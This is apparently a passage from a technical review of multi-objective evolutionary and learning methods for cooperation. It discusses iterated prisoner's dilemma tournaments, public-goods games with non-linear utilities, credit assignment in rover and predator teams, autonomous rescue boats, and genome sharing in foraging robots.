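Finocchiaro and Mathias asked whether strategies evolved with cooperation as an objective could compete in a tournament that counts only each player's own score. They compared Deb and Mittal's pair of objectives with three other pairs, two of which reward the number of rounds in which both players cooperate. In the three-strategy example, ALLC and TFT each have 20 such rounds and ALLD has none. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each pair to that example.

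| Name | Objectives | Front in the three-strategy example |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | high own score, low opponent score | ALLD |
| Communal | high own score, high opponent score | ALLC, ALLD, TFT |
| Cooperative | high own score, much mutual cooperation | ALLD, TFT |
| Selfless | high opponent score, much mutual cooperation | ALLC |

TFT dominates ALLC under the Cooperative pair of objectives because it cooperates with cooperators just as often and loses less to ALLD. Under the Selfless pair, being exploited counts in a strategy's favor because it raises the opponent's score.

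Finocchiaro and Mathias also evolved players on one objective at a time, either a high score of their own (Self) or a small difference between the two players' scores (Min-Diff). They encoded players in four ways: as Axelrod's table of 64 replies, as a table of eight replies to the opponent's last three moves, as the same eight-entry table with probabilities instead of fixed replies, and as a 16-state automaton. Training matches lasted 150 rounds, and each run lasted 5,000 generations. In some runs, the players faced 17 fixed benchmark strategies, Deb and Mittal's 16 plus Gradual, which retaliates and then forgives. In the others, the evolving players faced one another.

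Each objective or pair of objectives had its own sub-population of 30 players. All evolving players played in the same tournament, but they bred and competed for survival only within their sub-population. A Communal player that lost heavily to a Selfish one could therefore survive if it did well by Communal standards. This arrangement allows a comparison of what the objectives produce, but it doesn't test whether cooperators could survive if everyone competed for the same places.

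After training, Finocchiaro and Mathias collected the 20 best players for each objective from each of 32 runs. They ranked each set of 640 by own score, kept the top 160, and drew ten at random for each tournament. Because a Pareto front does not rank the players on it, this use of own score was an added criterion, and the results describe the highest-scoring members of each group rather than typical ones.

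The main tournament, run 1,000 times, had 65 types of player: the 17 benchmarks and 48 evolved types, one for each combination of objective, encoding and training method. The type with the highest average score was a Cooperative one that used Axelrod's encoding and had trained within the evolving population. Cooperative types took six of the top 15 places, though they were only eight of the 65 entrants. Each of the four encodings also had a separate tournament. Among players trained on the benchmarks, Cooperative players came first in two of these and fourth in another, and Communal players finished between first and fourth in several. Without noise, players evolved with the Selfish pair of objectives also ranked above those evolved only for their own score, as Deb and Mittal had found.

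Players evolved only to maximise mutual cooperation did so badly that Finocchiaro and Mathias left them out of the results. That objective doesn't distinguish between always cooperating (ALLC) and tit-for-tat (TFT), so it doesn't reward players for defending themselves. Adding a player's own score as a second objective gives it a reason to retaliate.

The mix of opponents in the final tournament favoured cooperators, because eight of the 17 benchmarks never defect first and remained in the tournament however badly they scored. The comparison with single-objective players is also weaker when players trained against one another, because Finocchiaro and Mathias evolved the single-objective groups in separate runs, so Self players trained against different opponents from Cooperative players. Training against the benchmarks avoids this problem, and cooperative objectives did well there too.

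### Unfamiliar opponents, defectors and noise

Players that had trained only within the evolving population met many unfamiliar strategies in the tournament. Their scores were slightly lower and slightly more variable than those of players trained on the benchmarks. The overall winner had trained within the population, but eight of the ten best evolved types had trained on the benchmarks. The training opponents had little influence on whether cooperative objectives succeeded.

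Adding unconditional defectors (ALLD) to the training opponents made no significant difference either. Finocchiaro and Mathias tried 30 and 120 of them with Axelrod's encoding and found similar ranks and average scores. No player can achieve mutual cooperation with ALLD, so these matches add nothing to the mutual-cooperation objective. A Cooperative player can still improve its own score by defecting in return, but a Selfless player has no incentive to do so.

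Noise changed the result much more. Cooperative objectives produced strong tournament players when moves were reliable, but when every move had a 5 per cent chance of being reversed, in training and in the tournament, Self or Selfish types took all the top five places. At that error rate, two players who always intend to cooperate both do so in only about 90 per cent of rounds, even without retaliation. The evolved tables also show less cooperation. Among players with the eight-reply table that had trained against one another, the replies overall were almost evenly divided between cooperation and defection.

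A smaller, earlier experiment tested unfamiliar opponents more directly. In *Social Trends in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Finocchiaro and Mathias (2017) trained populations on 15 of the 16 benchmarks and tested the best player on the one left out. The Selfless player was typically the most successful, but only by its own objectives. ALLC would also look successful by that standard because it gives its opponents as many points as it can, so the test does not establish that Selfless players scored highly themselves.

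In the same work, 60 players began evenly divided among the four objective pairs, and in some experiments they could change pairs. The population usually converged on one or two pairs, often complementary ones such as Selfless and Communal. The pairs seem to have competed with each other, which the separate sub-populations in the later experiment prevented, but the scoring may have favoured the generous pairs. The opponent's payoff counted as a negative number for Selfish players and a positive one for Communal players. If a Selfish player and a Communal player always cooperated with each other, they would score (3, −3) and (3, 3) per round. If the algorithm compared these numbers directly, the Communal player would dominate the Selfish player even though they behaved identically. Finocchiaro and Mathias did not explain how they handled this, so the convergence is weak support for their suggestion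 that nations will follow once others start to cooperate.

### Public goods with two rewards

A public-goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of *n* players has *c* coins and either invests them or keeps them. The total investment is multiplied by a factor *f* and divided equally among all players, including those who kept their coins. When *f* lies between 1 and *n*, everyone does better if all invest than if none do, but each player gains by keeping their own coins.

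Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, split each player's payoff into two rewards: the share of the common pot, *g*ᶜ, and the coins kept, *g*ᴵ. The player combines them as

utility = (*g*ᶜ)^*β* + *g*ᴵ.

The exponent *β* is a property of the player. The table shows its effect for two players with four coins each and *f* = 1.5.

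| Own move | Other's move | Share of pot | Coins kept | Utility, *β* = 0.5 | Utility, *β* = 1 | Utility, *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invest | invest | 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |
| invest | keep | 3 | 0 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| keep | invest | 3 | 4 | 5.7 | 7 | 13 |
| keep | keep | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At *β* = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma. At *β* = 2 investing is better whatever the other player does, so the dilemma disappears. At *β* = 0.5 keeping is always better, and both players also prefer mutual keeping to mutual investment. The coin payoffs are the same in all three cases. Orzan and colleagues interpret *β* as an attitude to risk, since the return on an investment depends on others and perhaps on an unknown *f*. But *β* also changes how much a player values the pot when the return is certain.

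A higher *β* can also produce cooperation that makes everyone poorer. With *f* = 0.5, two investors get two coins each, whereas two keepers have four each. At *β* = 3, though, the investors value their two coins at 8 and prefer this outcome. The reverse happens at low *β*. With *f* = 1.5 and *β* below 0.5, players keep their coins and end with four each when they could have had six. Orzan and colleagues measure the harm of selfishness by the price of anarchy, which is the total utility of the best outcome divided by that of the worst equilibrium. This measure misses the lost coins. They report a value of 1, meaning no loss, for *β* below 0.5, because mutual keeping is then best by the players' own standards.

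Orzan and colleagues trained 20 neural networks by reinforcement learning rather than evolution. Four agents at a time played ten rounds, with *f* between 0.5 and 6.5. When all agents had *β* = 0.5, they moved strongly towards keeping their coins, even when *f* exceeded 4 and investing would have earned each of them more. *β* values of 2 or more greatly increased investment. In mixed groups whose *β* values clustered around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, agents kept their coins in the less generous games and no longer reached the cooperative outcome in the more generous ones. Wider variation in *β* raised average cooperation. Uncertainty about *f* also raised it, but only in games where keeping was the better choice.

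An agent's choice can also depend on whether it computes the utility of each outcome and then averages, or averages its rewards and then computes the utility. Researchers call the first criterion expected scalarised returns and the second scalarised expected returns. Take *f* = 0.5 and *β* = 3, and let *q* be the chance that the other player invests. Under the first criterion, investing is better when 1 + 7*q* exceeds 4 + *q*, so *q* must be above 0.5. Under the second, (1 + *q*)³ must exceed *q*³ + 4, so *q* must be above about 0.62. If the other player invests 55 per cent of the time, an agent using the first criterion would invest and an agent using the second would not, even if they have the same utility function.

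*A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) showed more generally that applying the utility before or after averaging payoffs can radically change the set of equilibria when utilities are non-linear. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) adds that a game may have no Nash equilibrium under scalarised expected returns, where the utility is applied after averaging. Two experiments on the same public-goods game may therefore disagree only because they applied the utility at different points.

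Agents can compare rewards by Pareto dominance instead of fixing a utility function. In a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, no agent can switch to a result that dominates its current one. With *f* = 1.5, a player who switches from keeping to investing always gains three coins from the pot and gives up four kept coins. Neither choice dominates, so all four combinations of moves in the table are Pareto–Nash equilibria. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) proves that these equilibria are exactly those that positive weights on the rewards can produce. In this game, an agent invests if its weight on the pot is above 4/7 and keeps its coins if it is below. Dominance therefore permits cooperation but does not select it, as with the front of ALLC, ALLD and TFT.

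### Preferences inside an agent and objectives in selection

Orzan and colleagues give the agent a second objective, which it uses to decide how to act. Finocchiaro and Mathias use the second objective in selection instead. Their Selfless player is a table or automaton without preferences, and the algorithm copied it because its opponents scored well. If the game changes, a lookup table plays the same replies, whereas an agent with preferences can work out a new response. Cooperators also face different pressures in the two designs, because an agent may value its partner's payoff while selection counts only the agent's own.

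In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025), each agent gives weight *δ* to its partner's payoff and 1 − *δ* to its own. Paired agents play a Nash equilibrium of the game with these weighted payoffs, but each reproduces according to its actual payoff. Agents inherit *δ*, which can mutate, and every agent in the initial population has *δ* = 0.

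With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator if 3 > 5(1 − *δ*), or *δ* > 2/5. It keeps cooperating with a defector if 5*δ* > 1, or *δ* > 1/5. An agent with *δ* between these values cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators, which is the opposite of reciprocity. An agent concerned enough to cooperate with cooperators also cooperates with defectors, and in this model defectors take over.

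If the reward for mutual cooperation is *R*, the first threshold becomes (5 − *R*)/5, which falls below 1/5 when *R* exceeds 4. With *R* = 4.5, agents with *δ* between 0.1 and 0.2 cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In simulations with 10,000 agents, cooperation evolved only when *R* was above 4, and even then the population cycled among defectors, conditional cooperators and unconditional cooperators, much like the cycles among ALLD, TFT and ALLC. Because the game is not repeated, agents must know each other's *δ* for this to work. Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge that incomplete information could change the outcome.

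A designer who selects for both players' scores would get a different result from the same payoffs. An unconditional altruist would remain on the Pareto front even with *R* = 3, because the 5 points it gives a defector would count in its favour. Where reproduction depends only on an agent's own payoff, concern for others can persist only if it brings the agent enough cooperation to make up for the payoff it loses by helping.

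Learning from repeated meetings can partly replace direct knowledge of a partner's preferences. In Dridi and Akçay's *Learning to cooperate* (2016), agents inherit an internal reward or punishment for each of the four outcomes of a round, learn from these during the game, and reproduce according to their material payoffs. A pair can settle on a fixed outcome only if it rewards both agents. Agents with an internal reward for mutual cooperation and a punishment for being exploited tended to be evolutionarily stable. Selfish rewards that always led to defection were also successful, while purely other-regarding rewards evolved only under special conditions.

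An outside institution that pays agents to cooperate can also have objectives. Researchers have usually asked how such an institution can get the most cooperation at the lowest cost. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) finds that the cheapest incentives for a desired level of cooperation need not maximise social welfare, and that the two aims require significantly different spending per individual. An institution that tracks only its costs and the share of cooperators could therefore meet both targets and still leave the population worse off than necessary. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) analyses donation and public-goods games with welfare as the central objective.

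## Simulated team tasks with shared credit and several objectives

The objectives in the previous section can only be computed if the algorithm knows what each player earned. Many team tasks have only one score for the whole team. Simulated rovers, predators and rescue boats that share a score gain nothing by defecting, but the algorithm has to work out which members earned it.

### Credit for one member of a team

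Suppose six rovers explore an area with three targets. Target P is worth 4 points and target Q is worth 6, and a single rover can observe either. Target R is worth 10, but only if two rovers are there at the same time. Rover 1 goes to P, rovers 2 and 3 both go to Q, rovers 4 and 5 go to R, and rover 6 stays where it started. The team scores 20.

If every rover receives the team score, the idle rover is as fit as its teammates. It is also fitter than a useful rover in a weak team, since a rover that observes P while its teammates achieve nothing receives only 4. In cooperative co-evolution, candidates for the same role compete after playing in different teams, so selection can favour an idle candidate that happened to have good partners.

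A difference evaluation removes much of this luck. Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, define it for agent *i* as

*Dᵢ* = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ + *cᵢ*),

where *G* is the team score, *z* describes what the whole team did, and the second term is the score after replacing agent *i*'s part with a fixed default *cᵢ*. If the default is simply that the rover is absent, the six rovers receive the following credit.

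| Rover | Action | Team score | Score without this rover | Difference evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | observes P alone | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | observes Q with rover 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | observes Q with rover 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | observes R with rover 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | observes R with rover 4 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | stays idle | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The credits add up to 24 instead of 20, because the team loses the whole reward for R if either rover 4 or rover 5 is removed. Rovers 2 and 3 receive no credit, although the team needs one of them at Q. If rover 3 moved elsewhere, rover 2's credit would rise to 6, but if both left, the team would lose 6 points.

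Target R is also hard for the team to learn to observe. If rover 4 arrives without rover 5, R yields nothing, and rover 4 receives the same zero as an idle rover. Both rovers must arrive together by chance before either gets any credit for going there.

If the teammates' actions don't depend on agent *i*, the second term of the formula is the same whatever agent *i* does. The difference evaluation then ranks the agent's possible actions in the same order as the team score, so an agent can't raise its own credit by lowering the team score. For the same reason, a difference evaluation doesn't prevent relative overgeneralisation. If every candidate is paired with every possible partner, subtracting the second term lowers every candidate's average by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. In the climbing game, selection on the average would still favour c. The difference evaluation helps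 when each candidate is paired with only a few partners, because subtracting the second term removes much of the variation due to good or bad teammates.

### Difference evaluations in larger teams

Colby and Tumer tested this idea on teams of 10 to 100 agents, with a separate population of neural networks for each agent. In their rover task, each target contributed its value divided by the squared distance to the closest rover, summed over 25 time steps. A rover's difference evaluation for a target was therefore how much it improved on the next closest rover, and a rover that was closest to no target received zero. For example, with a target worth 12 and two rovers at squared distances of 2 and 3, the closer rover receives 12/2 − 12/3 = 2 and the other receives nothing.

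In a second task, agents started together and had to spread out. The team score was the average distance from each agent to its nearest teammate. Colby and Tumer argued that removing an agent would always raise this average, so they replaced each removed agent with a default one at a distance of 1. Their printed formula for this task adds that default to the other agents' distances and subtracts nothing, so the rover task is the clearer test of a difference evaluation.

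They compared four algorithms. The first gave every agent the team score, and the second gave each agent its difference evaluation. The third added leniency to the difference evaluation, testing each candidate in ten teams at first and in one fewer every 200 generations. The fourth kept a hall of fame of the best complete teams so far. Half of a candidate's fitness was its difference evaluation in its current team, and the other half was the change in score when it replaced its counterpart in the best stored team.

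The difference evaluation improved on the team score by up to 50 per cent, and by up to 75 per cent with the hall of fame added. The hall-of-fame version did best in every experiment (100 runs for the spreading task and 50 for the rovers), and its lead over the team score grew with team size. In the spreading task, leniency made almost no difference to teams of ten but helped more as teams grew.

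The hall of fame supplies an estimate of the ideal partners, as Panait, Wiegand and Luke had done with the history of a run, so a candidate can score well even if suitable partners are currently rare. The difference evaluation alone does not correct for a shortage of suitable partners. Colby and Tumer plotted performance against generations, but the lenient version tests ten times as many teams early in a run, and the hall-of-fame version also has to evaluate candidates in the stored team. The gains might be smaller if the methods were compared with equal numbers of trials.

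### Complementary roles in predator teams

A shared score can be enough to evolve cooperation when there are only three agents. In *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* (Yong and Miikkulainen, 2009), three predators chase one prey on a 100 by 100 grid. An agent that leaves the grid on one side returns on the opposite side. The prey moves as fast as the predators and always away from the nearest one, so predators that chase it as a pack never catch up. To catch it within 150 moves, they have to approach from different directions.

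Each predator had its own neural network, and each hidden neuron of each network had its own population. The algorithm drew neurons at random to build three networks, tested the three predators together, and gave the team's fitness to every neuron involved. Yong and Miikkulainen, in *Cooperative Coevolution of Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report on the same task, give the fitness as

(*d*₀ − *dₑ*)/10 if the prey escapes, and (200 − *dₑ*)/10 if a predator catches it,

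where *d*₀ and *dₑ* are the predators' average distances from the prey at the start and the end. No two squares are more than 100 moves apart, so every capture scores at least 10 and no failure scores more than 10. In the 2009 experiments, evolution began with a stationary prey and continued through six stages, in which the prey became faster and more evasive.

The successful teams divided the work. In a typical strategy, two predators moved east and the third moved west until the prey was directly north or south of them. The first two then chased it north, while the third stayed in the prey's column as a blocker. Because the edges of the grid join up, the prey ran from the chasers towards the blocker. These predators could not sense one another, and each reacted only to the prey, whose movements depended on all three predators. Researchers call this stigmergy, meaning coordination through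 changes in a shared environment.

Yong and Miikkulainen compared these teams with two alternatives, using ten runs for each design. Predators that also received their teammates' positions, a simple form of communication, took more than twice as many generations to solve the task. A single network controlling all three predators took about 50 per cent longer than the communicating teams. The differences remained when all three designs used networks of the same size, with random noise filling the unused inputs, so network size did not explain them.

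The noise did not slow evolution, but the teammates' positions did, probably because the predators evolved to use them. In communicating teams, more than 90 per cent of a predator's actions depended on where its teammates were. The predators switched between several strategies, and each predator had to learn to respond to many situations. When Yong and Miikkulainen set the connections from the position inputs to zero in the initial population, only 14 per cent of actions came to depend on teammates, and the teams evolved about as quickly as those without communication.

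Fixed roles also worked better against unfamiliar prey. When the prey moved three times as fast and chose a random direction 20 or 50 per cent of the time, teams without communication still caught it in about half of the tests, significantly more often than communicating teams. Neither kind did well against a prey that always moved right, because this made their usual strategy useless. In another experiment, where the predators started at random positions, every design took longer to evolve, but teams without communication still evolved fastest.

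The advantage depends on the task. Yong and Miikkulainen expected communication to be necessary if several predators had to be in position at the same time, or if obstacles could prevent one of them from doing its part. The predators' roles also had to evolve together. When three predators were each trained alone and then combined, they all chased the prey in the same direction and never caught it. Teams of three identical, communicating networks solved the task in only 3 of 100 runs, because all the predators started with the same actions and rarely took on different roles.

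### Searching for new team behaviour

Team fitness worked much less well in a similar task without staged training. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Avoiding Convergence in Cooperative Coevolution with Novelty Search*, used teams of three and five predators that could not sense each other. Selection on team fitness produced no solutions in 20 runs with each team size. The tasks also differed in that this prey could escape from the arena and ignored distant predators. Still, Yong and Miikkulainen also found that predators failed when placed in the final task from the start, because they rarely got close enough to the prey to discover how to catch it.

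Gomes and colleagues attributed the failure to populations that adapted to one another too early and settled on poor teams. Their remedy was novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. A list of numbers describes each behaviour, and a candidate's novelty is its average distance from the 15 most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive. They combined this with fitness:

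score = (1 − *ρ*) × fitness + *ρ* × novelty,

with both terms normalised and *ρ* set to 0.5.

They measured novelty at two levels. The team description recorded whether the predators caught the prey, how long the chase lasted, how far from the prey they finished and how widely they spread out. The individual description recorded, for example, a predator's own speed and distance from the prey. In the team version, a candidate received credit for any new behaviour by its team, regardless of what it contributed itself.

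Gomes and colleagues repeated the comparison in a simplified football task. Three players of different speeds kept a ball from an opponent, and their fitness was the number of passes they made. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how widely and evenly each method explored the possible behaviours over a run.

| Task and level of description | Fitness only | With team novelty | With individual novelty |
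|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators, team behaviour | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Five predators, team behaviour | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Football with a slow opponent, team behaviour | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Football with a fast opponent, team behaviour | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Three predators, individual behaviour | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Team novelty led to significantly higher fitness than selection on fitness alone in all four tasks. Individual novelty produced the widest range of individual predators but fewer new kinds of team, and it led to significantly lower fitness than team novelty. When every population keeps changing, its members have little time to adapt to their partners. With team novelty, the populations still settled on compatible behaviour, but they changed it once it was no longer new.

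The goal partly guided this search, since half the score was fitness and the description of team behaviour included whether the predators had caught the prey. A first capture is highly novel among teams that have never caught anything, so including captures in the description directs the search towards success. A designer who didn't know which features mattered would have to search a larger range of behaviour, much of it irrelevant.

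### Individual and team objectives

Gomes and colleagues fixed the balance between fitness and novelty in advance. Pareto dominance instead lets a designer keep objectives separate, including some that reward the individual and some that reward the team. In *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, Rollins and Schrum (2017) compared combinations of individual and team objectives for three predators chasing two prey on a grid whose edges wrap around. They evolved each predator in its own population of 200, tested each candidate in ten random teams, and used NSGA-II to select within each population.

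Each predator's individual objectives were the number of prey it caught itself and its final distance from each prey. The team objectives were the total number of prey caught and the three predators' average distance from each prey. Once any predator had caught a prey, every predator's distance from that prey counted as zero. Some populations evolved with the three individual objectives, some with the three team objectives and some with all six.

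Rollins and Schrum also varied the neural networks, which had either one module or two. A module is a set of outputs for choosing a move. In a network with two modules, each has an extra output that gives its current priority, and the module with the higher priority chooses the move. The table summarises the best teams after 300 generations, over 30 runs of each combination.

| Objectives | One module | Two modules |
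|---|---|---|
| Individual | most prey caught, slightly short of perfect | nearly all prey caught |
| Team | far fewer prey caught | nearly all prey caught |
| Both | about the same as individual | nearly all prey caught |

The team objectives failed with one module even though the task requires teamwork. Rollins and Schrum suspect that the distance objective is to blame because it discourages blockers. Suppose, in a simplified case with one prey, that a team of two chasers and a blocker catches the prey in half its trials. In the other trials, the chasers finish 5 squares away and the blocker 50, an average of 20. The team's average distance over all trials is therefore 10. A pack of three chasers never catches the prey but always finishes 5 squares away. The pack has the better distance and the team with the blocker has more captures, so neither dominates, and NSGA-II can keep both.

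Under the individual objectives, each chaser in the first team has an average distance of 2.5 and dominates a member of the pack that has caught nothing. The blocker still has a poor average distance of 25, but it competes only within its own population and no longer lowers the chasers' scores. It may also catch prey, because a prey between equally close predators flees from one of them at random.

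Yong and Miikkulainen's fitness formula also includes the team's average distance, yet it gives a higher score to the team with the blocker. If the predators start 50 squares away on average, that team scores 3 in each failed trial and at least 10 in each capture, for an average of at least 6.5, compared with 4.5 for the pack. Combining objectives can therefore work better than separating them when the designer knows that one of them, in this case capture, matters most.

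Two modules made up for the poor objectives. The evolved predators typically used one module for aggressive chasing and the other for blocking or moving into position. Rollins and Schrum suggest that a behaviour with little initial benefit can survive in a seldom-used module until the rest of the team makes it valuable. The modules helped the other populations mainly by speeding up evolution. The two-module teams were significantly better than one-module teams evolved with individual or combined objectives only during roughly the first 100 generations.

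Balch had earlier found that robots learned identical behaviour from individual rewards and different behaviours from shared ones, which Yong and Miikkulainen cite as a reason to reward the whole team. The success of individual objectives seems to conflict with this finding, but in the predator task no predator can reliably catch prey alone, so even individual objectives can reward complementary roles.

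Distance in these experiments is a proxy, an objective that matters only because it guides early evolution towards captures. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, list proxies as an advantage of using several objectives because proxies can help the desired behaviour evolve. They also found that exploring several trade-offs yields more varied behaviours. The pack of chasers shows the danger of a proxy, since a team can do well on distance while losing the role that makes captures possible.

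### A bonus for varied movement

NSGA-II can also overlook differences in behaviour that have not yet affected any objective. A team of idle rovers and a team that is exploring may both score zero, although the explorers are closer to finding a reward. Santos and colleagues therefore added a bonus for varied movement to every objective:

new score on objective *i* = *fᵢ* + *βĤ*.

To compute *Ĥ*, their algorithm measures the distance from the rovers' joint position at each time step to the fifth-nearest joint position in the same run, then averages the logarithms of these distances. Teams that visit widely separated positions receive a higher value. Unlike the novelty score of Gomes and colleagues, *Ĥ* does not compare a team with other teams, so a whole population that wandered in the same way would receive the full bonus.

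The size of *β* determines whether the bonus separates teams with similar scores or outweighs the task scores themselves. Suppose team A scores 5 on each of two objectives and team B scores 4, but B's *Ĥ* is 3 higher, which corresponds to distances about 20 times as large. With *β* = 0.05, B gains 0.15 on A, and A still dominates. With *β* = 0.5, B gains 1.5 and dominates A despite doing worse on both original objectives. Santos and colleagues warn of this distortion and used 0.05, the most promising value in their preliminary tests.

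In their first task, two rovers started near two targets, one for each objective. A target yielded 1 point for every time step that both rovers spent there. Two similar targets behind a wall yielded 5 points per step, but to find them the rovers had to give up the easy points and go around the wall together. In the second task, nearby targets were worth 1 point and needed one rover, while distant targets were worth 3 points and needed two rovers. The two objectives were the points collected in the first half of the run and the points collected in the whole run.

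| Task | Hypervolume without bonus | Hypervolume with bonus | Increase | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets behind a wall | 822 ± 165 | 973 ± 142 | 18% | 29 |
| Early and late rewards | 42.7 ± 3.3 | 63.3 ± 5.8 | 48% | 3 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors. In the first task, the difference of 151 is only about 0.7 times its own standard error, assuming independent runs. Some runs probably found the better targets early and others never did. The increase in the second task is larger relative to the variation, but it comes from only three runs per setting. Choosing *β* for its good results in preliminary tests may also have made the method look better than it is. Santos and colleagues describe the second experiment as preliminary and call for more trials.

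### Rescue vehicles on a river

Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, tested evolved teams outside simulation. Small autonomous boats had to reach simulated swimmers in an area of 100 by 60 metres, avoid collisions and stay within the boundary. The swimmers were randomly chosen locations, and each boat received their approximate directions and distances.

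Only the rescue behaviour evolved. Each boat had its own population of 50 neural networks that output a desired speed and heading. The team score was the number of swimmers reached. Selection used both whole-team results and each boat's difference evaluation. If two boats visited the same swimmer, neither got credit for the rescue, as with rovers 2 and 3 at target Q. Each team trained for 30,000 simulated missions before going onto the water.

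Gonzalez and colleagues programmed obedience to existing rules rather than evolving it. One behaviour followed the international right-of-way rules for vessels, and another turned the boat back near the boundary. At each moment, the rescue behaviour and the two programmed behaviours rated the possible speeds and headings. The boat weighted the ratings by behaviour, added them, and chose the speed and heading with the highest total. On the river, a separate safety filter could override this choice to prevent a collision.

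For comparison, they replaced the evolved behaviour with a simple hand-designed one that steered each boat towards the centre of all the swimmers it could sense. Both versions used the same programmed rules and safety filter. Three trials used eight boats and 40 swimmers. In two more, four boats had to reach 20 swimmers, once without interference and once with a person steering another vessel to obstruct the boats. The table gives averages for the first three measures and totals over all deployments for the rest.

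| Measure | Eight boats, hand-designed | Eight boats, evolved | Four boats, hand-designed | Four boats, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmers reached in 300 seconds | 38.3 of 40 | 37.0 of 40 | 19.0 of 20 | 18.3 of 20 |
| Seconds to reach all swimmers | 327 | 503 | 304 | 331 |
| Distance travelled by the team, metres | 2,891 | 2,316 | 1,239 | 1,253 |
| Close encounters, under 8 metres | 8 | 12 | 14 | 6 |
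| Near misses, under 4 metres | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Boats that left the area | 6 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

The evolved teams ran on real boats without collisions, but they did not outperform the simple hand-designed team overall. Gonzalez and colleagues see no clear winner in rescue speed. With eight boats, however, the hand-designed team reached the last swimmer sooner in all three trials, while the evolved team travelled about 20 per cent less distance. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the shorter distance to the difference evaluation's penalty for redundant visits. With four boats, the distances were almost equal.

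The programmed rules did not reliably keep the boats inside the area or far enough apart either. Almost half of the boats in the evolved eight-boat deployments left the area, because the rescue behaviour could outweigh the boundary behaviour and produce wide turns near the edge. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest giving the boundary behaviour more weight. The safety filter was meant to keep boats 13 metres apart, but in 13 of the 14 deployments at least two boats came within 8 metres of each other.

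In a separate simulation, Gonzalez and colleagues tested the effect of changing the weights after training. Four boats evolved over 100,000 missions without the right-of-way behaviour and then worked among eight other vessels that got in their way. The researchers increased the weight on the right-of-way rules in steps of 10 per cent, ran 50 missions at each setting, and kept the settings that no other setting dominated on rescues and near misses.

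The evolved team's best settings dominated those of the hand-designed team and offered a choice between more rescues and fewer near misses. An operator could use the weights to make an evolved team more cautious or more daring without retraining it. With the hand-designed behaviour, a single setting was best on both measures after 200 and 300 seconds. The weights stayed fixed on the river, so only simulation supports the advantage of adjusting them.

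## Evolved robots and digital organisms

Each of the river boats had its own population, so a boat never competed with its teammates for offspring. Many other experiments evolve all the robots in a single population, where a robot that helps a teammate may be helping a rival. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) defines cooperation as an act that raises the fitness of both helper and recipient, and altruism as one that lowers the helper's fitness. Whether altruism evolves depends largely on whether the designer gives teammates the same genome and whether the designer has the algorithm select individuals or teams.

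### Shared genomes and the level of selection

A robot's genome is the string of numbers that encodes its controller, usually the connection weights of a small neural network. In a homogeneous team, every robot has the same genome. In a heterogeneous team, the robots are no more genetically similar than robots from different teams. The level of selection is independent of team composition, because the algorithm can choose either the best individuals or the best teams as parents in both cases.

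Suppose robots work in teams of ten and earn 10 points each if nobody helps. A robot that helps loses 2 points and gives each of its nine teammates 1 point. A mutation then produces one genome for helping in a population of non-helpers, and genomes reproduce in proportion to their scores.

| Team | The algorithm selects | Scores after the mutation | Change in the helping genome's chance of reproducing |
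|---|---|---|---|
| Shared genome | individuals | all ten robots help and earn 17 each | +70% |
| Shared genome | teams | the team earns 170 instead of 100 | +70% |
| Different genomes | individuals | the helper earns 8, each teammate 11 | −20% |
| Different genomes | teams | the team earns 107 instead of 100 | +7% |

When teammates share a genome, the level of selection makes no difference here, because a team's chance of selection is the sum of its members' chances. When their genomes differ, selection among individuals removes the helper. Selection among teams favours it only weakly, because the nine teammates that don't help get the same 7 per cent advantage, and ordinary differences between teammates can easily hide the helper's contribution.

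### Three foraging tasks

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared all four combinations. Teams of ten simulated robots, each about the size of a sugar cube, searched a 50-centimetre square arena for tokens and pushed them to a white wall. One robot could push a small token, which earned that robot 1 point. A large token needed at least two robots and earned every team member 1 point, including those that had not helped. The arena held six small tokens in one task, four large tokens in another, and all ten in the third. Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations, with 20 runs per combination in each task.

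In the mixed task, the large tokens account for 40 of the 46 points a team can earn. But an individual robot gains no more from a large token than from a small one, and large tokens are harder to push. A robot that leaves the large tokens to others still receives its point for each one, and can collect small tokens in the meantime.

| Task | Shared genome, either level of selection | Different genomes, individuals selected | Different genomes, teams selected |
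|---|---|---|---|
| Small tokens | good | best | worst |
| Large tokens | best, by up to 70% | lower | lower |
| Both | best, mainly large tokens | lower, mainly small tokens | lower, mainly large tokens |

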